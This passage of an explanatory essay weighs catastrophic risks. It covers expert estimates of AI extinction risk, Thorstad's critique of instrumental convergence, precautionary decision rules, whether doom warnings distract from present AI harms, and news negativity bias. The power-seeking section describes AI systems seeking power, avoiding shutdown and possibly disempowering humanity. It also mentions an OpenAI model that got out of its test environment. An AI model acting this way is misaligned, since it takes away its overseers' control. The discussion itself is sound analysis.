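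One person may be able to do little about a large risk. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a $400 contribution would lower it by about one in a trillion. Paying for so small a reduction may feel like giving in to a Pascalian mugging, but a billion such contributions would fund the whole package. If every contributor rounded their own effect down to zero and gave nothing, together they would lose a one-in-1,000 chance of saving billions of people. It makes more sense to judge the package as a whole and then ask who should pay for it.

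### How far experts disagree about AI

The usual objection to estimates of extinction risk from AI is therefore that nobody can say which of them to believe, rather than that they are too small to count.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

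The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower estimates in a 2022 tournament, when it asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It later had a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics discuss their disagreement for weeks, but neither group changed its mind much.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
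|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome from AI | 5% |
| Sceptics in the later project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | about 0.1% |
| Worried group in the later project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | about 20% |
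| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI killing everyone within ten years | above 10% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since some include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. The public's estimates are closer to those of the AI researchers than to those of the superforecasters. Coleman and colleagues' 2026 median for extinction within a century was also 5%, though it counted extinction from any cause.

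A good forecasting record is of limited help here. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups badly underestimated the pace of progress, though this doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger.

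In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field looked at the reasons for the disagreement. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", an idea behind one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

### Thorstad on power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. An AI system with almost any goal might therefore seek power, and a sufficiently capable one might permanently take power from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of this idea do not support such a strong conclusion.

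Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to show that many AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them.

Researchers have examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple, and that language models understand much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it said no on moral grounds.

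Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is roughly that keeping options open serves most possible goals. Being switched off leaves a system with no options, so avoiding it serves most goals. Thorstad imagines giving the system another choice, a "Dreamland" with a huge number of harmless states in which it counts sheep. By the same reasoning, going to Dreamland and staying there would serve most goals. He concludes that we can learn little about the goals a trained system will have by counting possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her.

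This is a good objection to treating the mathematical result as proof of danger. The evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker, because a system's answer to a question may not match what it does when it can act. The OpenAI model that got out of its test environment in 2026 did something its developers had not intended, although it was not trying to disempower anyone. Thorstad accepts that some systems will have unwanted goals that nobody detects, and gives no probability of his own.

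Thorstad's critique should lower a high estimate only as far as the estimate rests on this argument. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI this century at 10%, attributes eight of those ten percentage points to power-seeking, and cuts the eight to two after reading the critique. The AI risk is then 4%. With Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 17% to about 11.5%, and Shulman and Thornley's package still narrowly passes on their cautious inputs. If the same person instead adopts the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, the total falls to about 8%, and the package fails on the cautious inputs but passes easily on the preferred ones.

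A probability can enter the sum even when people disagree about it. If someone thinks the sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 20% are equally likely to be right, the expected risk is about 10%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the higher estimate, so the argument should mostly be about how much to trust it.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some people think even this goes too far, because nobody has good grounds for calling the two groups equally credible. Uncertainty is called deep when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would supply them. Heal and Millner, in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, think much of the climate problem is like this.

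One response is to follow the maximin rule, which means ignoring probabilities and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can ban a new chemical or allow it. A ban would cost at most $1 billion. Allowing the chemical would probably do no harm, but might poison the country's water. Under maximin, the government should ban the chemical, however unlikely the poisoning is.

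Maximin would be absurd if people used it everywhere. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone offered a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using conditions set out by John Rawls. Under these conditions, people should use maximin only when they have little or no reliable information about probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the worst outcomes must be realistic. Harsanyi's example fails the first two conditions, because there are reliable statistics on plane crashes and the better job is worth a lot to the person.

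The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to prevent an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The best-known objection, from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that preventing the activity might also cause serious harm, in which case the principle forbids both the activity and the ban. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that bans genetically modified crops may have less food.

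Weitzman had a similar worry about his own theorem and asked whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He noted that some remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and deliberately cooling the planet, may have fat tails of their own.

In later work Sunstein accepted a form of precaution for catastrophic risks. He thought maximin could be reasonable when the worst outcome is terrible, nobody can estimate its probability and avoiding it costs fairly little. Compulsory safety tests for AI could meet that standard. A long halt to AI development is a harder case, because it might delay a treatment for the next pandemic. If the worst outcome of a halt is a plague that kills billions and the worst outcome of continuing is extinction, maximin favours the halt. But if someone can describe a way for the plague to kill everyone, maximin no longer favours either option.

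A less extreme approach is to look for policies that keep losses below some limit under many models, without deciding how likely each model is. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* does this for climate policy. But somebody still has to decide which models are plausible enough to include, just as Gardiner's readers have to decide which outcomes are realistic. It is easy to exclude the mugger's magic powers, and almost everyone would include a severe pandemic. Whether to include extinction from AI depends on the same disputed judgements that made people want to do without probabilities.

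## Whether warnings of doom crowd out other concerns or stop people acting

Ethan Mollick complains that AI doomsday talk is "stealing all the attention". If he is right, a newspaper editor who cannot tell how likely extinction is can't assume that printing the warning does no harm. Whether he is right depends on whose attention he means. A reader can worry about AI, fraud and floods in the same evening, but a front page has room for only one lead story and a parliament votes on one bill at a time. People might go on worrying about fraud after newspapers stop covering it, or newspapers might cover it every day while the government does nothing. Researchers have good evidence about what people worry about, but much less about what newspapers cover and what legislatures and funders take up.

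### Whether people run out of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) warned that frightening people about climate change might make them care less about other dangers, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry. Her main evidence came from an exercise in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions with and without a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. With the forecast, they worried more about the weather but less about politics, although the political situation was the same.

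The result is suggestive, but the farmers were deciding what to plant, so the forecast gave them a good reason to concentrate on the weather. The result does not show that they cared less about politics a week later.

Covid provided a much bigger test of the idea that people have only so much worry. If they do, the pandemic should have made them less worried about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change showed no significant change. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents' own families, the average fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55%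 of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

Attention, by contrast, fell. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Without the pandemic, worry about climate change might have risen, because the 14 months between the surveys also included school strikes, wildfires in Australia and a British law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050. But *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers, including Weber herself, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

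Studies of Twitter give the original idea more support. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examined nearly 24 million tweets about climate change and found that people expressed less fear and anxiety in them when Covid surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. An earlier analysis, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, also linked rising Covid cases and deaths to changes in how people discussed climate change. But tweets only record what people choose to write. If the most anxious climate campaigners spent a week tweeting about Covid instead, the remaining climate tweets would look calmer even if nobody's worry had changed.

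People who face one danger can even worry more about another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, about 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The survey took place only once, so this might just mean that anxious people gave high answers to both questions. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a conference paper, reports that fear of climate change rose in 19 EU countries between January and autumn 2022, but Europe also had an exceptionally hot summer in between.

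The evidence is still mixed, as *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* acknowledged in 2026. But most of the surveys do not fit the simple version of the idea, in which each new worry pushes out an old one.

People can stay worried about a problem and still become less willing to pay for a solution. Other crises can weaken support for an expensive policy, but they do not always do so. Genschel and colleagues, cited by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, asked more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries about a tax on fuel. Reading a short text about the climate crisis raised support by 12 percentage points, to around 40%, but support was only about 30% when the researchers also reminded people of Covid and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a German experiment, however, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war did not make people less willing to support climate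 action.

### What happens when people read doomsday headlines

Covid and the war were already happening when researchers did these studies, whereas human extinction may never happen. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested warnings about extinction directly, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

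The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment included all three kinds of rating.

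The table shows how people who read the doomsday headlines differed from the control group. Asterisks mark differences that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
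| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The numbers in the bottom three rows should be negative if the doomsday headlines distracted people from immediate harms, but only one of them is. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result only just missed statistical significance, so it deserves some weight, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

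Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in response to the paper that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

The experiments were large and well designed, but they tested only part of Mollick's complaint. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, so the experiments cannot show the effect of reading such headlines for years. The ratings also didn't force anyone to choose between the two kinds of harm, since a person could give both nine out of ten. When people have to choose, as in Coleman and colleagues' ranking, extinction can end up well down the list.

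The control group also read no headlines, so nobody in it had an article about biased AI replaced by one about extinction, which is the choice the newspaper editor has to make. Hoes was careful on this point in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

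### Newspapers and funders

Space in a newspaper is limited, but the share given to any one subject can grow. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month about AI, nine on present harms and one on extinction. After a famous warning, it prints 30, with 18 on present harms and 12 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number of articles about them has doubled. A critic of such warnings could cite the smaller share, while a defender could cite the larger number. Both would also have to look at coverage outside AI, because the 20 extra articles took space from other subjects, perhaps malaria or the local courts.

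Google searches from the spring of 2023 offer a rough test of whether warnings of doom crowd out concern about present harms. In March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after these warnings than in the months before, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Interest in present harms did not collapse, but ChatGPT had made people curious about almost everything to do with AI, so searches about bias might have risen even more without the warnings.

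Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. The first grant was still running, so Ford's yearly support rose from $114,000 to about $557,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. However, foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have planned some of this spending before the warnings appeared.

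More recent figures suggest that extinction had not taken over public attention by 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These figures predate Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post of September 2026.

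### Why a parliament may have to choose

Political scientists who study agenda-setting, the process by which issues get a government's attention, point out that legislatures can consider fewer issues at once than voters can. Committees can examine many bills at the same time, but the full chamber usually has to debate them one by one.

Suppose a parliament has 1,000 hours of debate a year and spends 800 on budgets, emergencies and other business it can't avoid. Ten major bills, at 20 hours each, fill the rest. If warnings of doom persuade ministers to add a bill on catastrophic AI, they have to drop one of the ten, even if every voter wants all 11. They will probably drop the one they care about least, which may have nothing to do with AI. The warnings might also help with present harms. If they persuade ministers to set aside 40 hours for AI instead of 20, there may be time for a bill on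 deepfakes that would otherwise have waited another year.

The clearest example of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international talks were better suited to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those other talks produce results, but it left less time for ministers to discuss bias at the summit.

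Members of the US Congress introduced bipartisan bills that autumn on deepfakes, election interference and the transparency of AI systems. The bills show that legislators had not forgotten present harms, but introducing a bill takes almost none of the chamber's time, and most bills never reach a vote. Narayanan thinks that campaigners against present harms and campaigners against extinction have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

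The public's worries may have little effect on these decisions. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters don't consider an issue important, officials, institutions and lobbyists mostly decide what happens. If so, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that doomsday headlines don't distract ordinary readers, but the same warnings could still lead ministers to drop a bill on fraud.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible. The review treats the effects on regulation and funding as an open question. Swoboda and colleagues are generally sceptical that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, but they accept that technology executives could draw attention away from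 those harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves. A critic would still have to show that warnings of extinction gave those executives their influence, since it could also come from running some of the world's richest companies.

### Whether frightened people act

Some critics of doom narratives worry instead that readers who think the world is ending will give up. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested this on 59,440 people in 63 countries by comparing 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. One used "doom and gloom" messages about its consequences. In another, people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future about what they were doing to limit climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

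The gloomy messages were the best way to get people to share information about climate change on social media, raising their willingness by 12.1%. But sharing takes one click, so the researchers also offered a tedious task. Participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight. People who had read the gloomy messages completed fewer pages than the control group. The messages also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change.

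The tree result may reflect how long the approaches took rather than gloom making people give up. Three other approaches also reduced tree planting, including the letter to a child, which had raised support for climate policy more than any other approach. The approaches that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the reductions remained, however, when the researchers adjusted for time. More than half of the control group had also completed all eight pages, which left little room for any message to increase planting.

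Fear seems to help more when people know what to do about the threat. Health campaigners have learned over decades that warnings about smoking and disease tend to work better when they include a practical step, such as a number to call for help with quitting. The step also has to be a good one. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a later comparison in which telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, though environmental agencies widely promote this approach.

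Even people who do act may stop too soon. Weber called this the single action bias: a worried person often does one thing to reduce a danger, feels better and does nothing more. In the early 1990s, American farmers concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed or how they sold their crops, or to lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. A reader who shares a frightening article about AI might likewise feel they have done their part. But Vlasceanu and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since people willing to share climate information also planted more trees, whichever message they had read.

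The best evidence about which messages about AI move people comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

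The paper's four authors all work for advocacy or policy organisations, or for firms that advise them, and the paper recommends the kind of campaign that some of them run. But they believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. More importantly, the method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. The researchers also asked what people found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition or called a politician. Finally, three messages about extinction are a small sample of those possible, and a single message can skew a topic's average. One badly worded message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

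If these results hold outside the survey, warnings of extinction are a poor way to get most people to act, which also makes them less likely to draw many people away from other causes. The warnings may be more likely to crowd out other concerns in organisations where a few people who find them compelling control a budget or a timetable.

### What the complaint can rest on

The claim that warnings of doom take attention from present harms is well supported when someone can show that a warning diverted a limited resource, such as debating time or grant money, from one of those harms. The British summit comes close to being such a case. There is much weaker support for the claim that people have only so much worry, or that reading about extinction makes them care less about bias or fraud. Nor can every article about extinction be counted as a loss, because some may bring new readers and money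 to AI's other problems.

The newspaper editor can run only one investigation a month. If she gives the next slot to extinction, the story on slanted news has to wait, whether or not readers could have worried about both. She could run it the following month, unless another warning takes that slot too.

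## Biased news and feeds, as a problem to rank and as a distortion of the ranking

If the newspaper editor gives her next slot to the story on slanted news, the reporter will have to make readers care about it. The easiest way is to warn that feeds are driving society to ruin by convincing everyone that it is doomed. This warning is itself a doom narrative, though some people who dislike such narratives have repeated it.

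### The bloomer's paradox

Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued that AI safety is not a corporate plot, calls this the bloomer's paradox. A bloomer thinks the world is mostly getting better, the opposite of a doomer. The audio version of his essay, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Bloomer's Paradox* (2025), begins with Jason Pargin's novel *I'm Starting to Worry About This Black Box of Doom*. A woman named Ether persuades Abbott, a recluse, to drive her and a mysterious box across the United States, as evidence grows that the box is a nuclear bomb. Ether argues that the real black box is the algorithms that choose what Abbott sees online. They have left him thinking that the world is too far gone for anyone to have children.

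On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarizes this view, uncharitably by his own admission, as saying that people should stop treating today's problems as unprecedented crises, except for doomerism, "which really is an unprecedented crisis that risks destroying us." His other example is the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote about China's policy of punishing bloggers whose weary posts become popular. In a passage preserved in Scene Wiki's *Tyler Cowen*, Alexander calls Cowen oddly enthusiastic about the policy. Cowen did not condemn it, and wrote that people who spread "negative emotional contagion" are very probably part of the problem, whatever they are saying. Alexander asks whether warning of an epidemic of gloom so dangerous that governments may have to suspend liberal values to stop it isn't also negative contagion.

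He accepts that "none of this is logically contradictory", because every other crisis could be an overreaction while this one is real. But he would hold doomerism to the same standards as any other problem. He would set a fairly high but reachable bar for tackling such problems through study, activism and regulation. For censorship, or for accusing people of being the Antichrist, he would set a bar that almost nothing short of an emergency could meet. The investor Peter Thiel had used that kind of language about people who want to halt technology.

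Several readers replied that there was no paradox. One wrote that anyone who expects climate change or online propaganda to literally destroy the world is too much of a doomer, but that someone who expects them to cause many avoidable deaths is "just being realistic". Another thought the paradox arises only when people forget cost-benefit analysis. This reader argued that if doomerism were the ultimate problem, solving it would require a society in which nobody could publish bad news. A modest remedy may do more good than harm if doomerism is one problem among many.

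These readers are right, and the paradox is a fair criticism only of bloomers who demand emergency measures.

The best argument for giving pessimism special treatment, made by one reader, is that it weakens efforts against every other problem. If known policies could prevent ten million deaths a year, and despair stopped governments from preventing 1% of them, despair would cause 100,000 deaths a year. If despair halved society's ability to solve problems, the loss would be half of what society could otherwise have saved, which is not worse than all other problems combined, as the reader claimed. No one knows the real percentage, and pessimism can have mixed effects. Gloomy climate messages, for instance, made people share more information but do less of a tedious task to plant trees.

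### What people click on and what newspapers cover

Pargin has said that he gave his novel an ominous title because ominous titles get people's attention. Someone who sees 25 trees, one with a tiger behind it, has good reason to ignore the other 24.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly bad news attracts readers. The researchers used 22,743 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The random assignment let them separate the effect of the wording from the appeal of the story. The data covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which received 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views.

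In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. Only about 1.5% of views led to a click, so one more negative word would have raised the number of clicks per million views from about 15,400 to about 15,760. The effect on readers is small, but an editor who tests thousands of headlines and always keeps the one with the most clicks will gradually print gloomier ones.

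When Robertson and colleagues looked at particular emotions, they found that words associated with sadness attracted clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them. Upworthy was known for uplifting stories, so its readers may have differed from other people. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study of Upworthy's experiments, explains that earlier research had mixed results. People post more happy messages than unhappy ones on Twitter, yet bad events are easier to remember and do more to change opinions. Both can be true if people prefer to write about good events but read about bad ones.

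Sharing adds to the effect. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, a 2024 study of about 95,000 articles from four British and American news sites, found that social media users were 1.91 times as likely to share the negative ones. People who get their news only through social media may therefore see a gloomier selection than the sites' readers do, and journalists who want their work to spread have a reason to write more negative articles.

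The result is easiest to see in coverage of death, because good records exist to compare it with. The latest version of Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* counted mentions of 15 causes of death in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News in 2023. These were the 12 leading causes in the United States plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, and together they accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these 15 causes but received about 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism caused about 1% of the deaths and received more than half of the coverage.

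The three outlets have different politics but similar coverage, so a reader who switched from Fox News to the *New York Times* would get much the same picture of what kills people. An earlier version of the comparison, which used the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, also found a large mismatch.

The mismatch between coverage and deaths comes partly from the nature of news. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) points out that few readers want to hear that the death rate is the same as yesterday. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) argues that news is bound to distort reality because nothing unusual is happening in most places at most times. In a note on the method, Acisu (2025) agrees that nobody should expect coverage to match deaths exactly. A murder may expose a police failure that officials can fix, while they probably learn nothing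 new from the thousandth report of a heart attack. The mismatch does harm when readers, or the ministers who answer to them, judge how deadly something is by how much coverage it gets.

The comparison also can't show whether newspapers write too much about extinction, because there is no death toll to set beside the articles.

It also doesn't show that feeds have made people more pessimistic. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, which one of Alexander's readers cites, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". But another reader collected Gallup's figures on whether young Americans will have a better life than their parents. The share who thought so was 71% in 1999, 44% in 2011, 60% in 2019 and 42% in 2022. If feeds were the main cause of pessimism, optimism should not have risen by 16 points between 2011 and 2019, when smartphones became nearly universal. The economy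 and the pandemic probably explain much of the change.

### How coverage and concern feed each other

The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) how a small difference in coverage can become a large one. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reader who has just seen three reports of plane crashes will probably overestimate the danger of flying.

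In an availability cascade, many people make this mistake together. A vivid story makes a danger easy to remember, so people talk about it. Others who know little about the subject take the talk as evidence that the danger is serious. Some who doubt this keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. The public then seems more united than it is, so editors print more stories and politicians promise to act, which leads to more coverage. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start such cascades availability entrepreneurs.

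One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s residents campaigned for help, journalists covered them heavily, and the government eventually moved hundreds of families. In 1980 Congress created Superfund, an expensive programme to clean up toxic sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence that the chemicals had made residents ill was too weak to justify a response on that scale.

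Simple arithmetic shows how much the feedback can matter. Imagine two equally deadly dangers, each of which starts with 100 articles. For the first, every 100 articles worry readers enough to prompt another 60, which prompt another 36, and so on:

total articles = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 250

The second danger has more frightening pictures, and every 100 articles prompt another 95. The initial 100 articles therefore grow to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 2,000. Someone who judged the two dangers by their coverage would think the second was eight times as bad.

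Cascades can also do good. One may be needed to draw attention to a real danger that everyone has ignored, and the people who start it may be entirely sincere. Kuran and Sunstein proposed better protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and publishing a database where anyone could look up the size of a risk. They did not want to stop cascades by limiting what people could say.

### How much harm misleading stories do

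An analyst can't rank biased coverage beside malaria or floods by knowing only how it differs from reality, without also knowing how that bias affects people.

The best measurement concerns Covid vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied 13,206 links about vaccines that Americans could see on Facebook in early 2021. They ran experiments on 18,725 people to measure how reading such stories changed their willingness to get vaccinated. They then used ratings from ordinary people and a machine-learning model to predict each link's effect, and multiplied that effect by the link's number of views.

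Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. They lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an average of 0.05 percentage points across Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. Unflagged stories that still encouraged doubts about vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

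Many of those stories were accurate. A *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a Covid vaccine and that officials were investigating. Nearly 55 million people saw it, more than six times the total views of all the flagged stories. The headline was accurate but omitted how many people had received the vaccine safely.

The researchers estimated that without the sceptical stories, about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated. Removing only the flagged falsehoods would have added about 65,000. Both figures are predictions that depend on several assumptions. Participants in the experiments had to look at stories they might have scrolled past at home, and many people who say they will get a vaccine never do. The researchers allowed for that gap, but they could not check whether the Facebook users were vaccinated. They also left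 out videos and posts without links, which may have done more harm. The 46-fold difference between the two estimates is more trustworthy than the three million figure, because most of these problems affect both kinds of story.

One subject on one platform during a pandemic may be close to the worst case. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that public debate often exaggerates the problem. Most people see little false or inflammatory content, and the small minority who see a lot of it are usually looking for it. Budak and her colleagues also doubt that algorithms are the main reason this minority sees so much, or that social media is a leading cause of political polarisation.

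One of the studies behind this conclusion found that 1% of the Twitter users in its sample accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sites during the 2016 American election. If 10,000 people see false stories a million times in all and the exposure is that uneven, 100 of them see 8,000 stories each and the rest see about 20 each, although the average is 100. A campaign to educate all 10,000 would mostly reach people who hardly need it, which is why Budak and her colleagues would concentrate on those with the most exposure. They add that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that the harm may be worse elsewhere.

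The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, gives a very different impression. It asks experts in business, government and universities to rate the severity of a list of global risks. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first for the next two years in the 2024 and 2025 reports. In the *Global Risks Report 2026*, based on more than 1,300 responses, they came second, behind economic confrontation between countries and ahead of extreme weather and war.

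The survey measures what these experts worry about, not deaths, lost income, or what a remedy would achieve. The bloomer's paradox may also apply to it. The experts read the news, so a cascade about misinformation could have raised misinformation's rank, just as cascades raise the rank of other dangers.

Budak's review and the vaccine study, both co-written by Watts, are consistent even though they seem to conflict. Outright falsehoods reach few people, while true but misleading stories from respectable newspapers reach tens of millions. On this evidence, fake news deserves a lower rank than the Davos experts would probably give it, and ordinary slanted news may deserve a higher one. Because the forum uses a single category, we can't tell which of the two the experts had in mind.

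### Why the harm is hard to price

Deaths that result from misleading news are recorded under other causes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the three million people who skipped the vaccine died of Covid as a result. The stories would then have caused 3,000 deaths, valued at $42.6 billion using the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per life. But the Covid statistics already include those deaths, so an analyst who lists Covid and misleading news as separate problems and adds up the deaths from each counts them twice.

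She can avoid this by comparing policies instead of problems. If better reporting would have saved 1,000 of the 3,000 people and extra clinics would have saved 1,500, she can compare the cost of each. She also has to check whether both would have saved some of the same people.

The prices people put on social media are no easier to use. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to stop using TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if everyone else stayed on it. But the students would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. An economist who asked only the first question would conclude that TikTok benefited the students, while one who asked only the second would conclude that it harmed them. Neither figure isolates the effect of misleading information, because students may dislike TikTok for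 wasting their time and still not want to miss what their friends are watching. An informed public may also be valuable in ways that no such price measures.

Biased news differs from the other problems in the ranking because it can distort the estimates for all of them, as well as the estimate of its own harm. An error in a flood survey affects only the estimate for floods. Voters who get their idea of danger from newspapers will overrate murder and underrate heart disease, and a minister who surveys them about what they would pay for safety will copy the mistake into her analysis. The harm from biased news therefore includes the losses from the bad decisions it causes, such as spending vaccine money on sea walls in the false belief that floods will wipe out humanity.

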